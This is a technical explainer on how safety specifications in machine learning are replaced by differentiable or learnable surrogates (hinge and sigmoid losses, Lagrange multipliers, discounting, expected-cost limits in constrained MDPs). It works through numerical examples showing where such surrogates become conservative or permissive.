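# Replacing safety specifications with tractable surrogates in optimization

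## What does it mean to optimize a surrogate in place of a safety specification?

Designers build nearly all modern machine learning systems by choosing a numerical objective and running a training algorithm that adjusts the system's parameters, often billions of them, until the objective stops improving. Safety requirements are hard to optimize this way because a system either meets a requirement such as "never enter an unsafe state" or violates it, while most training algorithms need a quantity that changes gradually with the parameters. So designers optimize a surrogate, which is a quantity that does change gradually and that they expect to track the requirement.

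"Surrogate" is the usual name for the differentiable or estimable quantity that training optimizes or constrains in place of a specification. The designer's intent is what they want the system to do or avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down exactly. A specification states that intent formally, so that any given system either satisfies or violates the specification.

The demand for small changes comes from gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training. For each parameter, the algorithm computes how fast the objective would change if that parameter moved slightly; the list of these rates is the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. A yes-or-no requirement gives this procedure nothing to work with. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, consider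 the demand that a classifier label at least 80% of examples positive. The share of positives is a count. It stays flat under small changes to the parameters and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. (Missing gradients are only one obstacle: some specifications cost too much to check, and some provably cannot be settled by any finite sample.)

### Where meaning gets lost

Part of the designer's intent can be lost when the designer writes the specification, when a surrogate replaces the specification, and when finite data provide only an estimate of the surrogate.

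*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates how a formula can lose part of the designer's intent with a robot that should carry a mug across a room, reasonably fast, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write an expression that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and wrong placement, but this omits much of what the designer wanted. The paper also describes a résumé screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but it favored résumés resembling those of people Amazon had already hired and marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". In research on robust image classifiers, the usual specification requires that no change to the input below a fixed size alter the predicted class, on the assumption that a person would not notice such a small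 change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls these regions of permitted changes "convenient but imperfect proxies for human perception".

Rudner and Toner use the term "design specification" for whatever the designer builds in, which covers both the formal statement and the training objective. In the mug story, one formula serves as both, but often the two are different. A designer can have a good, exact specification on paper and train on something else because the exact one gives no gradient.

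Demographic parity, a fairness specification, requires a classifier to accept the same share of applicants from each group. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) express this as a difference between two probabilities. They then replace the probabilities with frequencies in a training set, and finally replace the yes-or-no acceptance decision with a smooth function of the classifier's score. They call the difference between the frequency version and the smooth version the surrogate-fairness gap, and point out that satisfying the smooth constraint perfectly does not guarantee parity.

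Their derivation samples before smoothing. The order is a matter of convenience, and the two errors add up either way. The sampling error alone can be large. If 40% of a model's outputs are unsafe, a sample of five will contain at most one unsafe output about a third of the time, and the model will pass a 25% limit by luck. More data shrinks that error but not the difference between the specification and the surrogate, which would remain even if the designer could inspect every output the system will ever produce.

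### Conservative, permissive, or both

The solutions that satisfy a constraint form its feasible set. The specification has one feasible set, and the surrogate with its threshold has another. A surrogate is conservative if its feasible set lies inside the specification's. Every solution it accepts then satisfies the specification, but it may reject others that do too. A surrogate is permissive if its feasible set contains the specification's, in which case it accepts every solution that satisfies the specification, along with some that violate it. Many surrogates are neither, because the two sets only partly overlap.

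Suppose each output of a model has a harm score z, an output is unsafe when z is above 0, and the specification allows at most 25% of outputs to be unsafe. We compare two models that each produce only five outputs in total, so there is no sampling error. Three surrogates can replace the yes-or-no count of unsafe outputs. The hinge is max(0, 1 + z). The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The ramp is min(1, max(0, z)). With each surrogate, training requires its average over the model's outputs to be at most 0.25.

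| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | −3, −2, −1, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, −6, −6, −6 |
| True unsafe rate | 0.20 (complies) | 0.40 (violates) |
| Mean hinge | 0.34 (reject) | 0.44 (reject) |
| Mean sigmoid | 0.27 (reject) | 0.21 (accept) |
| Mean ramp | 0.04 (accept) | 0.04 (accept) |

The hinge never falls below the count it replaces, because it exceeds 1 for every unsafe output and is at least 0 for every safe one. An average hinge under 0.25 therefore guarantees an unsafe rate under 0.25. This makes the hinge conservative, and it rejects model A even though A meets the specification. The ramp never rises above the count, so it is permissive and accepts model B, which violates the specification. The sigmoid gives the wrong result for both models. It adds to model A's average for safe outputs near the threshold (0.38 for the score of −0.5) and counts each of model B's unsafe outputs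 as only 0.52. It also ranks B as safer than A, although B has twice the rate of violations. The surrogate gap is the surrogate's value minus the specification's value at a given solution. For the sigmoid, it is +0.07 for A and −0.19 for B.

Optimization researchers call the conservative case a safe approximation or inner approximation. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives a method for building one when the specification is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation. This involves finding a function that is never smaller than that probability and keeping the function under the limit. The hinge is built this way. A better-known example is conditional value at risk, which here is the average score of the worst 25% of outputs, held at or below zero. According to *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained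 Optimization* (2025), it is the tightest inner approximation among convex ones, which have no false minima. Even so, the worst quarter of model A's outputs averages 0.06, so this surrogate also rejects the compliant model.

The sigmoid's error also matters outside toy examples. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) trained classifiers on two standard datasets, requiring each group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. (The "four-fifths rule" in US employment law sets that fraction at 0.8.) When a plain sigmoid replaced the accept-or-reject decision in training, the trained models' actual decisions were far from the limit the researchers had imposed. When they multiplied the sigmoid's input by 50, which makes the curve almost a step, the imposed and realized limits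 matched closely. The same change corrects the table above, giving 0.20 for model A and 0.40 for model B.

A steep curve could, in principle, make training harder. At a score of −0.5 its slope is under one billionth, so the surrogate provides almost no gradient there, much like the flat count it replaces. Khatti and colleagues found no added difficulty in training, though their networks had at most two hidden layers.

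A surrogate can also err in different directions in different regions. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) study surrogates fitted to data from a computationally demanding simulator. They call a surrogate pessimistic where it overstates the true constraint and optimistic where it understates it. Optimism is harmless where the optimizer never searches, but optimizers favor solutions that score well on the objective, and solutions that wrongly appear to be allowed often do. In one of their test problems, a pipe layout that the surrogate accepts can leave a junction of a water network below its minimum pressure.

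### A conservative surrogate for a policy

One conservative surrogate, simple enough to check by hand, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers model a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The designer adds safety to this model by marking some states as unsafe, such as the ice holes in Frozen Lake, a small grid world often used in experiments.

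*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) requires that wherever some available action could lead to an unsafe state, the policy's top-ranked action must be one that cannot. Whether an action is top-ranked is another yes-or-no condition with no gradient, so the paper instead constrains the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. If k of the actions are safe and their combined probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the top-ranked action is safe. If an unsafe action were top-ranked with probability p, each safe action would have probability at most p, so their total would be at most kp. That total would also be at most 1 − p, and together the two limits cap it at k/(k + 1).

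Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15 to three safe actions and 0.30 to an unsafe one. The top-ranked action is safe, but the surrogate rejects the policy because the safe actions total 0.70, below the threshold of 0.75. In verification terms, the surrogate is sound because it never reports that the property holds when the property fails, but it is not complete because it misses cases in which the property holds. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that such strictness may leave no policy in the certified region that reaches the goal, because their theorem guarantees only safety.

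### Two opposite meanings of "relaxation"

Much of this literature calls replacing a specification with a surrogate "relaxation", a word that has opposite meanings in different fields. In mathematical optimization, relaxing a problem means loosening its constraints. For example, a haulage firm that must buy whole trucks might first solve the problem with fractions of trucks allowed. The feasible set then contains every solution of the original problem and some that the original forbids, so the answer may be a forbidden one. A safety constraint relaxed in this sense is a permissive surrogate.

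In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) check whether any small change to an input can alter a neural network's predicted class. The set of outputs that such changes can produce is hard to search, so they enclose it in a larger, simpler set by relaxing each unit separately. A rectified linear unit returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If bounds show that a unit's input lies between −1 and 1, then at an input of exactly 0 the real unit returns 0, while the relaxed unit may return anything from 0 to 0.5. The verifier searches the larger set for an output that changes the class. If it finds none, the real set contains none either, so the network is provably robust to small changes in the original input. If it finds one, that output may not correspond to any real input, so the search doesn't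 settle whether the network is robust.

Enlarging the set of possible outputs shrinks the set of networks that pass, so the surrogate is conservative. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes this effect in sigmoid networks, where the relaxed calculation can fail to certify a robust network.

Machine learning researchers also use "relaxed" more loosely, for any constraint replaced by a differentiable version, whether that version is stricter or more lenient than the original. Cotter and colleagues warn that training on such relaxed constraints may either over-constrain the model or fail to satisfy the original constraints, as happened with the sigmoid for models A and B.

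### Prices, learned rewards and drift

Constrained optimization seeks the best objective value within a feasible set: the most helpful model, say, among those with an unsafe rate under 25%. Plain gradient descent has no means of respecting a limit, so the common method turns the limit into a price. Write g₀(θ) for the quantity to minimize, where θ stands for the parameters, and write the constraint as g₁(θ) ≤ 0. Training then works with the Lagrangian

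L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ·g₁(θ), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The procedure adjusts θ to lower L. It also raises λ while the model violates the constraint and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A fixed penalty keeps λ at the value the designer guessed in advance. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning and lists safety thresholds in language model alignment among the current uses of adaptive multipliers.

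When g₁ is a count, a surrogate has to replace it, but Cotter and colleagues noticed that only half of the procedure needs one. Adjusting θ requires the constraint's gradient, while adjusting λ requires only its value. Their method therefore uses the smooth surrogate to adjust θ and the exact count to adjust λ. For model B, the sigmoid's value of 0.21 would lower the multiplier, whereas the count's value of 0.40 raises it. With neural networks, the procedure may oscillate and never settle on one model, and their guarantee applies to a random mixture of several models.

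With language models, the objective often comes from people. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. Developers then fine-tune the language model, which has already learned to predict text, by training it further to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, from hundreds of human judgments about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. A cost model is a similar network that learns from human labels to score how harmful a response is. There is no written specification for this surrogate to stand in for, so it can't be compared with an exact count like the one in the table.

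Developers commonly add a charge for moving too far from the starting model, and the usual measure of that movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible outputs y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when P gives some probability to an output that Q rules out. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time and answers it 10% of the time, and after fine-tuning it does each half the time. The divergence of the tuned model from the starting model is 0.51 (with natural logarithms), while the divergence of the starting model from the tuned model is 0.37. A limit on KL divergence is therefore ambiguous unless the designer specifies which model comes first.

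## Why is the intended specification not optimized directly?

Four obstacles can keep a designer from optimizing the specification itself. One is the missing gradient, and another is that checking a yes-or-no condition exactly may take too much computation. For some conditions, no finite amount of experience is enough to guarantee a near-optimal policy. Finally, some intents, such as "give no harmful answer", have no formula, so developers have to rely on learned scores and test sets.

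The main obstacle depends on the system. For a chatbot, it is that nobody can write down everything developers mean by harm, even though each response is finite and a program can quickly search it for banned phrases. The requirement that a warehouse robot never hit a person can be written as a clear enough formula, but no training run can fully test it because "never" has no time limit.

### Missing gradients and expensive checks

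The zero gradient affects only systems whose output is a fixed function of their parameters, like the classifier that had to label 80% of examples positive. If a policy instead picks its actions at random and takes an unsafe one with probability q, its violation rate is q, which changes smoothly as training adjusts the parameters. Reinforcement learning algorithms can estimate the gradient of this rate from sampled runs, but only from runs that contain violations. If one run in a million contains a violation, about 99.9% of 1,000-run batches will contain none and give an estimated gradient of zero.

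Checking a specification exactly is hard because, for a network of rectified linear units, deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. We can confirm a proposed violation by running the network on that input, but every known method for finding a violation, or ruling one out, takes time exponential in the network's size in the worst case. Once we fix which units return zero, the network is linear and the check is easy, but there are about 10¹⁵ ways to fix 50 undecided units.

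A verifier that is fast on every neural network is unlikely to exist, because it could quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". It can be encoded in a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Rectified linear units can compute |x − ½| for each input, which reaches ½ only when x is 0 or 1. They can also compute min(1, a + b + c) for each clause, where a, b and c equal x for a statement "x is true" and 1 − x for "x is false". With n variables and m clauses, the sum of these terms can reach m + n/2 exactly when the problem has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches that value would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

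This is a worst-case result, and many real networks are easier to check than the ones that encode puzzles. But training would have to repeat the check after every update, and each check would still give only a yes or a no. Wong and Kolter's relaxation avoids the search but fails to certify some robust networks.

### Specifications about an endless run

The remaining obstacle concerns behaviour over time, and more computing power does not help with it. The usual language for specifying such behaviour is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems. A formula combines facts about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. G A ("always A") is true of a run if A holds at every step, and F A ("eventually A") is true if A holds at some step. "Never enter an unsafe state" is written G ¬unsafe, where ¬ means "not". *On the (In)Tractability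 of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses standard control exercises in LTL: a cart must keep a pole upright (G up), a car must reach a hilltop (F goal), and a pendulum must swing up and from some point on stay up (F G up).

Researchers turned to such formulas because rewards are easy to get wrong, whereas logic is, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), concise and intuitive to people. Every infinite run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so the natural aim is to find the policy most likely to satisfy it.

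The usual standard for success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N interactions with the environment, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

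For LTL, Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Stay safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. However long a run has been safe, it could still become unsafe, and however long it has gone without reaching the goal, it could still reach it.

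### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses two environments with the same three states: a start g, a goal h and a bad state q. The system cannot leave h or q. At g the learner has two actions. One leads to h and the other to q, each with probability p, and otherwise the system stays at g. The action that leads to h is action 1 in the first environment and action 2 in the second.

A policy that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, and one that always takes the wrong action reaches q with probability 1. Mixing the two doesn't help, because whichever action triggers the exit from g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Any policy's probabilities of reaching h in the two environments therefore add up to 1. For any tolerance below one half, no policy is good enough in both, so the learner has to find out which environment it is in.

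Only an exit from g reveals that. In N interactions, the probability of seeing one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, this is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases the learner has seen nothing but g and can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that a failure probability of at most δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

which for δ = 0.1 and p = one in a million is about 1.6 million interactions. If p is one in a billion, it is 1.6 billion. A learner that does not know p cannot tell which budget is enough, and for any fixed budget some value of p defeats it.

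In these environments, "never reach q" succeeds and fails together with "eventually reach h", so it is just as unlearnable. The proof covers the remaining formulas by relabelling the states. Every formula that is not finitary has a loop of behaviour that a system can repeat any number of times while the verdict stays undecided. The relabelling makes waiting at g look like that loop, and makes h and q lead to opposite verdicts. The result holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without travelling there first.

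Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) separately proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. It attributes this to a lack of robustness. A policy that is optimal in one environment can have no chance of satisfying the specification in another, even if their transition probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Finite data give only approximate transition probabilities, so a policy that is optimal for the estimated environment may have no chance of satisfying the specification in the real one.

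A learner may well find an excellent policy in some environments, but no finite amount of data would let anyone guarantee that it has.

### Discounting as a surrogate

The common way around the theorem is to discount. The designer picks a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and counts a failure at step n as γⁿ instead of 1, so that failures in the distant future count for almost nothing. Suppose a policy that has not yet failed does so with probability p at each step. Its discounted failure is

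pγ + p(1 − p)γ² + p(1 − p)²γ³ + … = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1% and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.09, although the policy is certain to fail eventually. The surrogate gap is therefore about −0.91. The 0.09 is the probability that the policy would fail before a random deadline if each run had a 1% chance of ending at every step, and so lasted about 100 steps on average.

An error of that size would be tolerable if the surrogate still ranked policies correctly, but it may rank them incorrectly. Suppose a second policy fails at the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise never fails. It satisfies "never fail" with probability 0.9, while the first policy satisfies it with probability 0. Yet the second policy's discounted failure is 0.099 and the first's is 0.090, so minimizing discounted failure would select the first policy, which is certain to fail.

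Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that no discounted reward can rule out such reversals for either "eventually reach the goal" or "never leave the safe states". For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, there are transition probabilities under which the policy that maximizes it is not the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Rewards averaged over the long run do preserve the best policy for both specifications, but these averages are as sensitive to tiny changes in the transition probabilities as the specifications themselves, so they don't restore the PAC guarantee.

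Whether a discounted surrogate is permissive or conservative depends on the formula. Discounting can lower the count of failures but never raise it, so a limit on discounted failure is permissive: a policy can meet it even if its true failure probability exceeds the same limit. For "eventually reach the goal", the surrogate is conservative because discounting reduces the credit for success, so a policy with a discounted success of at least 0.9 reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9.

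The designer gets a learnable objective in return, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains why. An objective that gives each infinite run a score is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, because the learner can ignore everything after step H. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the learning algorithm needs only finite computation. "Never fail" violates the continuity condition, because two runs can agree for a billion steps and still score 1 and 0. Discounting satisfies it, because the scores of runs that agree for H steps differ by at most γ^H. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though Yang, Littman and Carbin know of no learnable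 objective in earlier work that violates it.

Discounting can also be applied to whole formulas. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ. "Always A" scores 1 − λⁿ if A first fails at step n, and "eventually A" scores λⁿ if A first holds at step n. The logic is PAC-learnable, but a contradiction can score well above zero. No run satisfies "always A, and eventually not A". However, the score of "and" is the lower of its two parts' scores, so with λ = 0.99 a run that keeps A true for 69 steps and then makes it false scores almost one half. A designer who accidentally wrote conflicting requirements like these would get a policy that maintains the safety condition for a while and then violates it.

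The same paper proves that if the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, for instance to count how long it has already waited. Ordinary LTL never requires that, and neither does the version with a single shared discount factor. (Replacing "and" with the lower of two scores is one of several ways to make logic numerical, a subject that belongs with training losses for logical requirements.)

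### Rewards that are exact only in the limit

A natural response is to raise the discount factor λ towards 1 until the surrogate agrees with the specification. The table shows the discounted failure of two policies that are both certain to fail eventually. The last column gives the number of steps a learner must plan for to get within ε = 0.01 of the true score, using the formula log ε / log λ from Alur, Bastani and colleagues' learnability proof.

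| Discount factor | 0.1% risk per step | One-in-a-million risk per step | Steps to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 46,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 460,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99999, the first policy's score is nearly correct, but the second's is still badly wrong. To choose an adequate factor, the designer has to know roughly how small the relevant probabilities are, which is the information that was missing.

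The best-known schemes for general LTL formulas have the same property. They translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the formula and some of whose states are accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Xuan and Wang (2024) analyse a widely used version with two discount factors in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount later rewards by γ_B, while other states give no reward and discount later rewards by γ.

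If γ = 1, a run with infinitely many visits collects a total reward of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A run with only k visits collects 1 − γ_B^k, which tends to 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The expected total therefore tends to the probability of satisfying the formula. But the designer cannot set γ_B to 1, because the reward 1 − γ_B would then be zero everywhere. Several papers set only γ to 1, but then the equations for the state values have more than one solution. Xuan and Wang prove that, for a fixed policy, the standard iterative method still finds the correct solution if it starts from zero. Their bound on how fast it converges depends on the smallest transition probability.

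For any particular environment, some discount factor below 1 is high enough that the surrogate's best policy is also optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues (2021) point out that this threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice people pick a large default. The continuity theorem implies that the two-discount objective is PAC-learnable at any fixed setting. That guarantee applies to the surrogate, and the designer can extend it to the formula only with independent grounds for thinking the setting is high enough.

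### Keeping the specification and assuming more

Another objection is that the theorem sets too high a standard, because it requires a single algorithm to work in every conceivable environment. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) trace the impossibility mainly to not knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability. Given a lower bound on that probability, their algorithm first learns which transitions are possible. This reduces satisfying any LTL formula to reaching some states while avoiding others, and the algorithm then learns a policy for the reduced task. Its regret is the total shortfall in satisfaction probability compared with the best policy. Over K episodes, the average shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√K, and the designer can use a computable bound to decide when it is small enough to stop.

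This keeps the specification intact and seems clearly better than discounting when the designer knows the environment well. But safety then depends on the lower bound being correct. Suppose an algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 0.1%. After about 4,600 uneventful tries of an action, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the action never leads out of the safe region. If the hazard actually has a probability of one in a million, those tries had less than a 0.5% chance of revealing it, and the algorithm certifies the hazardous action as permanently safe.

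*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) avoids fixing a lower bound on the smallest transition probability in advance. At stage k, its algorithm runs a PAC method with the assumed smallest transition probability, the tolerance and the failure probability all set to 1/2^k. Eventually the assumed probability falls below the true minimum, and the PAC guarantee holds from then on. Later the tolerance falls below the difference between the best policy and the next best, so any near-optimal policy is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some point on the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

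This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody can tell when that point has been reached without knowing the environment's probabilities. The paper also gives a worst-case bound on the difference between the best policy and the next best. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are all multiples of 10%, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the tolerance would not get that small until stage 193. In practice, the policies settled much sooner, at a median of stage 2 on nine standard benchmarks. On one of them, though, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16, so an engineer relying on those bounds would have had a good policy long before being able to show that it was good.

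Other algorithms return the best guarantee they can reach within a time budget. Yang and colleagues note that such a guarantee can be vacuous, allowing a probability to be off by as much as 1.

The remaining option is a finite horizon. "Stay safe for H steps" is finitary and so PAC-learnable, and for a physical machine it may be closer to the intent than "always", since no robot runs forever. A finite horizon changes the meaning of a ban on unsafe states only a little, but it changes other formulas more. Alur et al. (2023) observe that "A holds infinitely often" and "A eventually holds forever" both come to mean that A holds at the last step.

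The larger problem is the amount of data needed, which grows with the horizon. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for ten years takes about 3.2 billion steps. A hazard with a one-in-3.2-billion chance at each step has a 63% chance of occurring in that time. Telling the hazardous action from the safe one with 90% confidence takes at least 5 billion steps, or 16 years of operation, by the two-environment argument. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect that much experience in six days, but if the accident itself is the only informative event, at least one robot would have to have an accident.

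## What changes when a ban on unsafe states becomes a limit on average cost?

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses episodes with a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the rule "never enter an unsafe state" is learnable without modification, but most algorithms instead limit an average, such as the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Depending on where the designer sets the limit, it can allow policies that often break the rule or exclude policies that almost never do.

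The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which gives every step a cost as well as a reward and limits the cost. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step, the total cost C of an episode is its number of unsafe steps.

### Four limits on a random total

C varies from episode to episode because the policy's actions and the environment's responses may be random. A limit d can therefore apply to C in several ways.

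| Form | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Episodes that exceed d have probability zero |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d | The worst δ of episodes cost at most d on average |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of episodes exceeds d |
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | All episodes together cost at most d on average |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations in use. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies on average, with high probability or with certainty, and in whether it covers the whole episode or each step separately.

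For the same limit d, the almost-sure limit implies the other three. The CVaR limit implies the chance constraint because, if more than 5% of episodes cost over d, the worst 5% would also average over d. It implies the expected-cost constraint because the worst 5% cost at least as much on average as all episodes together. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR as a balance between expected-cost and chance constraints, but it is stricter than both.

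Expected-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other. A policy with zero cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the rest exceeds a limit of 5 in only 1% of episodes, but its mean cost is 10. The reverse failure is more common, and an example appears below. If d is zero and costs cannot be negative, the almost-sure, CVaR and expected-cost limits are equivalent, because a non-negative total can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1.

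Expected cost is the standard choice because it is additive. The expected total is the sum of the expected costs of the steps, as with reward, so an algorithm can learn both in the same way. It can estimate the total cost still to come from each state with a value function, which it updates at each step. For a fixed multiplier λ, reward minus λ times cost is another reward, so the Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The algorithm also needs to search only stationary policies, whose choice of action depends only on the current state.

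A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. Unlike an average cost, this probability is not a sum of separate costs for each step, because an unsafe step at time 80 adds to it only if the episode has had no earlier unsafe step.

### A mean limit that a third of episodes exceed

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what the average leaves out. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. The designer wants no episode to cause more than 5 units of damage, so the best policy is to go left five times and then right.

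Suppose the designer instead limits the expected damage to 5 and searches among stationary policies. There is only one state in which to choose, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of going left. The damage is k with probability p^k(1 − p), and its mean is p/(1 − p), which reaches 5 at p = 5/6. Damage exceeds 5 whenever the first six actions are all left, which has probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. One episode in six causes no damage and earns nothing, while the worst 5% of episodes average about 21 units of damage.

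The mean limit is a permissive surrogate for "never more than 5", because any policy that never exceeds 5 also has a mean of at most 5. The policy that always stops at five meets the mean limit and earns the same average reward as the erratic policy, so neither the objective nor the constraint gives a reason to prefer it. A search among stationary policies cannot find it, because stopping at five requires counting.

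The next table gives the highest p that each form of the limit allows, with δ = 5%.

| Limit on damage | Highest p | Mean reward | Episodes above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.83 | 5.0 | 33% |
| Chance | 0.61 | 1.5 | 5% |
| CVaR | 0.48 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| Almost-sure | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the reward lost in the lower rows is lost because the policies have no memory of past damage. Castellano and colleagues restore this memory by adding one number, the remaining damage budget, to the state. They prove that stationary policies are then sufficient again, even for the almost-sure limit.

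An agent that can count could also exploit a weakness in the chance constraint. It could stop after going left five times in 95% of episodes and go left a million times in the rest. This would satisfy the constraint, which restricts how often episodes exceed the limit but not by how much. A CVaR limit of 5 rules out this behavior.

To find out which actions a given budget permits, Castellano and colleagues compute k(s, a), the smallest budget with which action a in state s can be safe:

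k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

Here D is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from zero everywhere, gives the right answer. The formula contains no probabilities, so damage with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as certain damage. The learner only has to discover which transitions are possible, which takes fewer samples than estimating how likely they are. With 100 states, four actions and a probability of at least one in a thousand for every possible transition, about 16,000 tries of each action in each state are enough for 99% confidence. The designer has to know that lower bound on the probabilities, the same assumption Majumdar and colleagues needed for temporal logic.

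### Counting steps when the rule is about episodes

With a lower limit, the expected cost becomes a conservative surrogate. Suppose the rule is that at most 5% of episodes may contain an unsafe step, and let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. N is at least 1 in every episode that contains any, so

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

A designer who keeps E[N] below 0.05 therefore satisfies the rule. Wachi and colleagues note that chance constraints over a whole episode are hard to handle directly, and cite this inequality as a way to replace them with an additive cost.

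Keeping E[N] below 0.05 is stricter than keeping the share of unsafe episodes below 5% when unsafe steps cluster in the same episodes. E[N] equals P(N ≥ 1) multiplied by m, the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has any. If a robot that strays into a forbidden zone needs ten steps to get out, m is 10, and keeping E[N] below 0.05 means keeping the share of unsafe episodes below 0.5%. A policy that strays in 2% of episodes satisfies the 5% rule, but its E[N] is 0.2, four times the limit.

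A designer can remove this error by assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step of each episode. N is then either 0 or 1, and its mean is the probability of a violation. But the signal becomes sparser, because an episode with fifty unsafe steps now has the same cost as an episode with one.

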